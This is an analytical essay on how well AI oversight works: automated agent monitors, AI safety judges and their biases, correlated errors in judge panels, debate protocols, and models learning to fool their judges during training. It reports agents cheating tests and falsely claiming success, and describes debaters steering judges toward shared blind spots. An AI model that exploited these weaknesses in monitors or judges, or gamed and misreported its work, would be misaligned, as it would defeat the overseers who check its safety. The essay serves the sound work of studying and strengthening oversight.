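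Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even unredacted, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

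METR was also estimating how much AI speeds up the research as a whole, rather than Claude's share of the tasks. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely change the pace if people still do the slowest work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives METR's estimate as about 1.9 times the normal pace, and possibly as much as 3 times. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with its assessment. The two accounts don't directly conflict because they concern different models, but METR's estimate runs from just under a doubling to well over it, so deciding whether the pace has doubled takes a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was too confident in deciding that its newer Mythos 5.2 model did not cross the threshold.

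The *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. Criticism in such a review is useful whatever Claude's motives are, because people can check each objection on its merits. Approval is much less useful, because a misaligned model would have every reason to approve an unsound assessment.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic also uses automated monitors to supervise about 30,000 AI agents that do research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. One monitor examines every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people.

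So people see one flagged transcript in 2,000. If they confirm 45 of the 50, they learn that the most urgent alarms are usually right, but nothing about the problems that the monitors missed. Reading random unflagged transcripts would be a slow way to find missed problems. If one in 100,000 contained a serious problem, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Testers can learn more by planting known bad behaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it. The *Risk Report* has a section on evaluations of the offline monitor.

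### Safety judges compared with people

Auditors who check AI judges against human labels face the same selection problem. Safety testers routinely have a model decide whether another model's reply to a harmful request is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four openly available judges of this kind, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open models, mostly under prompts designed to get past their safety training. Hired labellers scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

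The researchers then balanced the data so that half the replies were harmful, which meant guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges scored only slightly higher.

The near-random results here apply only to replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People labelled only those replies to save labour, which excluded most of the easy refusals. A judge that correctly classified 900 plain refusals but only 52 of 100 other replies would score 95% overall and still be nearly useless on the cases that matter. High agreement in earlier tests and near-random results here can therefore both be correct.

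StrongREJECT also did badly, with people confirming only 1,437 of its 6,642 alarms, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, but the distribution of its scores supports this reading.) False alarms make a model look more dangerous than it is, so the error doesn't favour the developer. They can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge flags 60% of one model's replies and people confirm half of those alarms, while it flags 40% of another's and people confirm nine-tenths. The confirmed rates are 30% and 36%, so the model that looked safer is more harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends this correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of alarms that people confirm. This correction cannot account for harmful replies that the judge never flagged.

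### The effect of an apology

A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. If most of the safe replies in a test begin with an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will score well. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as safety judges on 2,303 pairs of replies, each compared by three people. In one test, they showed the judge a reply and a copy of it that began with an added apology. The two were equally safe, so the right verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test, they compared replies from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's replies, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also measured the effect of swapping the order of the replies.

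| Judge | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Change in win rate from an apology | Change in win rate from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 points | 15 points | 4 points towards the second reply |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 15 towards the second |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 29 towards the second |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 towards the first |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 towards the first |
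| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's abstract puts the largest preference at 98%. When two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison, so the first column shows how consistently a judge leans but little about how strongly. The shift of up to 15 points is a better measure of the harm in practice. It is still large enough to decide a comparison between two similar models, and the order of the replies often had a larger effect.

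Judges that were larger or agreed better with people were not reliably harder to sway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, whose Command R Plus was the most robust judge they tested. The results don't all favor the company, since its smaller Command R did poorly with identical replies, but an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

Both audits used public classifiers or models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to the graders that developers use now. The headline figures also do not measure whether judges favour models from their own family. They still make it hard to accept an AI judge's safety score just because the judge generally agrees with people.

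### AI-checked safety research

The stakes are higher when AI agents produce and check the research meant to show that the next model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from UK AISI, argues that this could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model in good faith, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. In the plan it examines, each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which then helps assess its successor. Supporters hope that if each increase in capability is small, the current agents will be able to do the research needed for the next.

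The difficult tasks are those that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a far more capable one. Because agents are trained on human approval, their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't know to look for, and write more papers than people have time to read carefully.

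The paper cites developers' own results on impossible coding tasks as evidence that agents already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed, but nobody has comparable knowledge for most safety research.

Even papers with no mistakes can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%), roughly fifty times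 higher. A reviewer who accepts the theory would have no reason to make this correction.

Debate could help by narrowing the dispute to a single step, but a person may still have to judge how relevant an experiment is, and experts disagree about relevance. The paper also finds that existing protocols cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other. This criticism deserves weight because three of the paper's four authors, including Irving, worked on the debate safety case.

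The argument is weaker as a comparison with human research. The paper acknowledges that human researchers also make systematic errors, such as nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief, without good evidence, in an ether that carried light. It gives plausible reasons why agents' errors would be harder to find, but doesn't measure how much harder. AI review could still be useful as an addition to human review. If people catch 60 of 100 errors and an AI reviewer catches half of the remaining 40, 20 remain. If the AI reviewer catches none of those 40, the result is no worse than human review alone. AI review does harm when people read less carefully because an AI has already checked the work, or when they count its approval as independent evidence.

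The paper proposes ways to measure this. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and compare their conclusions with the known results. They could also have non-experts supervise agents on tasks that experts can mark. In most fields, later experiments would expose an error that such tests missed, but an error about whether a powerful model is safe might be discovered only after its developer had deployed it.

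## Panels, outside judges and human labels as limits on bias

Developers can try to limit a judge's bias by controlling what it sees, adding other judges, or checking its verdicts against human labels. The least expensive of these is controlling what the judge sees, by showing it the answers in both orders and without their authors' names.

Hiding names or rewriting answers does not stop a judge from favouring a familiar style. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers more when names were hidden than when they saw the real names. Smaller models showed the opposite pattern. Hiding names may therefore make a large judge's favouritism worse. Rewriting the answers removes more of the cues, but at best it halved the preference for student models, and it does not correct a shared false belief.

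### Condorcet's theorem and effective votes

The usual argument for adding judges comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as voters are added. Three independent judges who are each right 68% of the time would produce a correct majority 76% of the time, and nine would do so 87% of the time. If the nine always made the same mistakes, their majority would still be right only 68% of the time.

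Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If one judge's errors have variance *v*, the average error of *K* judges has variance *v*(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*. The average of *n* independent judges would have variance *v* / *n*, so the *K* judges are worth

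*n* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent votes.

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes, ρ = 0 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.2 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

However many judges join, the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 when ρ is 0.39.

### Nine judges worth about two

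The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test (MNLI), each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common choice among 100 people as the right answer.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, but a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%. The predicted figure is higher than the 87% in the example above because there were three possible answers, so wrong votes could be split between two of them. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choices between two explanations of an event (AlphaNLI), and on choices between two chatbot replies (RewardBench).

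| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The number of effective votes measures how much the judges duplicate each other, not how accurate they are. The panel was most accurate on RewardBench, where it also had the fewest effective votes. The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the tests, but a developer would need the right answers to identify that judge.

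Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Giving more weight to accurate judges barely raised MNLI accuracy, to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the right answers to set the weights. A method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Across all four tests, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

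Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because the human annotators often disagreed about these sentences. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those items the panel had just 2.67 effective votes, and RewardBench has fixed answers. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favors people, because the majority view of the same annotators defines the right answer.

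Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found almost no benefit from juries of small models. They formed every jury of three from their five best judges, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries added only 0.06 percentage points once accuracy neared 89%. Three independent judges at that level would reach about 97%. In a separate test, letting three judges criticise and revise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every configuration. All these judges could see a reference answer, which makes their task easier than most oversight, so the study is weak evidence about juries that have to work out the answer themselves.

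A panel can also still favor one side without anyone being able to explain why. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury that judged 60 debates between different models. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. That side may have had the better arguments, but the researchers could not check this without known answers, and they did not rely on the jury's verdicts for their main findings.

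### Judges from other developers

A panel drawn from several developers should be most useful against family preference, because each judge favours a different family. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, and the panel has one judge from each model's family and one from a third. If family preference shifts each related judge's log-odds by 0.5 towards its relative, the three judges choose A with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 50%, and their majority chooses A exactly half the time.

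Now suppose a person replaces B, and all three judges have the same preference for AI prose. Each judge chooses A 62% of the time, but their majority chooses it 68% of the time, so the panel strengthens this shared preference even though it cancelled the family preference.

Judges differ a good deal in how they treat their own answers. Zhang and colleagues studied ten models on 500 requests from the Arena-Hard test. Relative to the other judges, the models ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%. Such opposite biases can partly cancel in a mixed panel. Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of small models from different developers beat a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction between this finding and the nine-judge result, because a panel can beat an average judge without beating the best one.

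The evidence on shared mistakes is much less encouraging. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was 0.389 for judges from different developers and about 0.44 for judges from the same one. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes. Kohli attributes this to the best judges failing on the same hard items. Goel and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

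Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The judges applied marking criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched it, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

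Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human ratings. If a rating is wrong and every judge gets the case right, they all appear to make the same confident mistake. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. Still, the judges' agreement limits what a second judge can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model settled the cases where it was confident and passed the rest to another judge. Its accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single judge. They used the right answers to choose the confidence threshold, so a developer without those answers would probably gain less.

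An outside judge is therefore worth having when the worry is favouritism towards one developer's models, but it protects much less against false beliefs common across the industry.

### Moving judges towards their average

Zhang and colleagues used a panel of judges to correct its own members without human labels. Ten models answered every request and judged pairs of answers. The researchers used each judge's verdicts to calculate an Elo score for every model, a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss. A small neural network adjusted how much each verdict changed the scores, based partly on how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own. Training pulled every judge's scores towards the panel's average.

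The correction raised the average correlation between a judge's scores and the human ranking from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 requests with human labels. Judges had scored their own answers between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average, and the correction narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above. The size of these improvements suggests that much of the original error was specific to individual judges.

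Zhang and colleagues also prove that the sum of the judges' absolute biases cannot increase in a simplified version of the method, where each judge's bias moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the panel's average bias. For example, three judges with biases of +60, −20 and +20 Elo points have an average bias of +20. Moving them halfway towards it changes their biases to +40, 0 and +20, and the sum of the absolute biases falls from 100 to 60.

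However, the average is still +20. If all three judges had started at +20, the procedure would have changed nothing. An accurate judge on a biased panel would become less accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method might reinforce a preference shared by most of the judges, such as a taste for long answers. Their theorem limits only the total bias relative to its starting value and does not cover the trained network.

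### How a jury can amplify an error

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots and proposes human juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify a bias that jurors share.

Suppose nine jurors vote independently on a question, and each has a 40% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong 27% of the time. On another question, the jurors still vote independently but all lean towards the wrong answer, so that each has a 60% chance of being wrong. The majority is then wrong 73% of the time. A jury therefore helps a dishonest debater on questions of the second kind, which gives the debater more reason to steer the debate towards them.

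Majority voting can also amplify biases caused by how a debate is presented. In the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people chose the first speaker about 60% of the time. If this was a true order effect, a majority of nine independent jurors would choose the first speaker 73% of the time. Showing each order to half the jury would cancel the effect, but there is no similar fix for a widespread false belief.

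According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) leaves four design questions open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together. Carro and colleagues' own experiments, in which seven AI judges did no better than three, provide only preliminary answers. The debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average debates, not the claims a skilled adversary would steer toward.

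### Redundant evidence inside a debate

Debate protocols can also overcount evidence that isn't independent. Prover-estimator debate can make an argument more stable by supporting each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and following the majority. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens when those pieces share a flaw. Its author does not work on debate protocols and says no specialist has checked the analysis, but readers can check the main point with simple arithmetic.

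If nine pieces of evidence each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.09% of cases. If all nine depend on one source and fail together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in both situations. According to the protocol's own paper, its human oracle cannot verify independence.

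The post also proposes a ceiling on this risk, based on a standard result in probability called Cantelli's inequality. If each piece is wrong with probability *p* and any two pieces have error correlation ρ, then with a very large number of pieces the majority fails with a probability of at most

ρ*p*(1 − *p*) / (ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + (½ − *p*)²).

With *p* = 10%, the ceiling is about 0.6% for ρ = 0.01 and 18% for ρ = 0.39. The ceiling can't be reached at high correlations, although the post claims it is always attainable. With ρ = 1, the formula gives 36%, but pieces that always fail together are wrong only 10% of the time.

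A protocol could refuse to rely on a majority when the ceiling is too high, but it would need an estimate of ρ from earlier debates by the same model. As the post points out, an adversary could build a clean record before introducing the shared flaw.

### Subtracting the bias that people find

Human labels allow a more direct correction. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 74% of them. People and the judge then both mark another 400 answers from the same source. The judge accepts 296 of these (74%), but people find only 256 correct (64%). The judge's estimated bias is 10 percentage points, and subtracting it from the first result gives a corrected accuracy of 64%.

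The judge's verdicts still make this estimate a little more precise. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points. If the judge accepted 56 wrong answers and rejected 16 right ones, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which would otherwise take about 520 human labels. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore add only as much precision as about 120 extra labels. Weighting the verdicts optimally would raise that gain to about 210 labels.

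This correction adjusts an average but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Subtracting the same 10 points from every reward also doesn't affect what the model learns in training, because the model learns from the differences between its answers' rewards. To change that, a developer would have to estimate the bias separately for features such as length or a confident tone, and would miss bias from any feature nobody thought to measure.

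Comparing models requires a separate bias correction for each one. If the judge overrates a related model by 10 points and an unrelated one by 4, subtracting the average bias of 7 from both scores still leaves the related model with a 6-point advantage.

Human labels can also be biased. If the judge accepts long answers 8 percentage points too often and people accept them 6 points too often, correcting the judge to match the human labels removes only 2 points of the bias. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. In the detective-story experiment, only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative technique. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests borrowing checklists from courtrooms,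 where they have reduced the variation between judges' decisions, but reducing variation does not remove a bias that people share.

Even experienced raters may give only rough marks. On one set of learners' essays used by Rao and Callison-Burch, individual raters matched the rounded average of the others' marks 51.4% of the time. A developer who uses marks like these to correct an AI judge needs enough raters for their random errors to average out, but averaging won't remove any bias the raters share.

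### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many true labels this kind of correction can save. By Kohli's summary, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. That condition usually holds in scalable oversight.

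The savings are so small because even an accurate judge's verdicts can correlate weakly with the truth. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best weighting, correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 900 times, but its verdicts don't vary with the truth, so *r* is 0 and it saves no labels.

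The most useful judge with the same accuracy would reject all 100 wrong answers, and its only mistakes would be rejecting 100 right ones, which gives an *r*² of 0.44. Measuring the model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,500 human labels without a judge and about 1,900 with this one, so even this judge saves less than half the labels.

The theorem is about estimating a model's performance, not about training. A developer with enough good labels can still remove the judge's average bias, but the theorem implies that a developer with a weak judge and only a handful of labels cannot precisely measure a stronger model's performance.

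### What a guarantee covers

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), which both Kohli and Rao and Callison-Burch describe, lets an AI judge decide only the cases in which it is confident enough and sends the others to people. The method sets the confidence threshold using a calibration set, a sample of cases with human labels, to guarantee that the judge's verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate.

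Suppose a developer fixes a confidence threshold in advance and tests the judge on 1,000 labelled cases. The judge's confidence meets the threshold in 600 cases, and people agree with it on 558 of those, or 93%. The developer can then be 95% confident that the agreement rate on similar cases above the threshold is at least about 91%, provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones. This limits how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases, but it does not limit bias towards a particular source, because all 42 disagreements could favour models related to the judge.

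### After the model trains against the judge

Training breaks that resemblance. In Wang's experiment with a half-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate was 24 points above the model's accuracy before training. After 150 steps, the acceptance rate was 91%. Subtracting the original 24-point bias would give an estimated accuracy of 67%, but actual accuracy had fallen to 25%.

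A sample labelled before training would not have represented the model's answers after training. Similarly, a bound on the fraction of questions a judge gets wrong, such as the ε in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, may not hold when debaters change which questions reach the judge.

A panel might slow this process, but it could also change which errors the model learns to exploit. With three judges and a majority verdict, a trick succeeds only if it fools at least two of them. Training would therefore favour mistakes that the judges share, and the correlation between the judges' errors on the model's answers could rise well above the value measured at the start. The panel studies by Kohli, Laddha and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues did not train models against their panels, so they cannot show how large this effect would be.

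Developers could keep collecting human labels during training. At Lambert's price of roughly $1 to $10 per label, a fresh sample of 400 would cost $400 to $4,000, which a large developer could afford many times over. They might need new samples often, though, because Wang's smallest model took only about 26 steps to fool the 3-billion-parameter judge to a set level.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the programming and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, recommends auditing two things before using debate to label rewards on a new kind of task: whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge uses the critique to check the work or just trusts it. One audit at the start would not be enough, because a model in training keeps producing new kinds of answer. The audit also requires labels, which people cannot supply where they cannot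 tell right answers from wrong ones.
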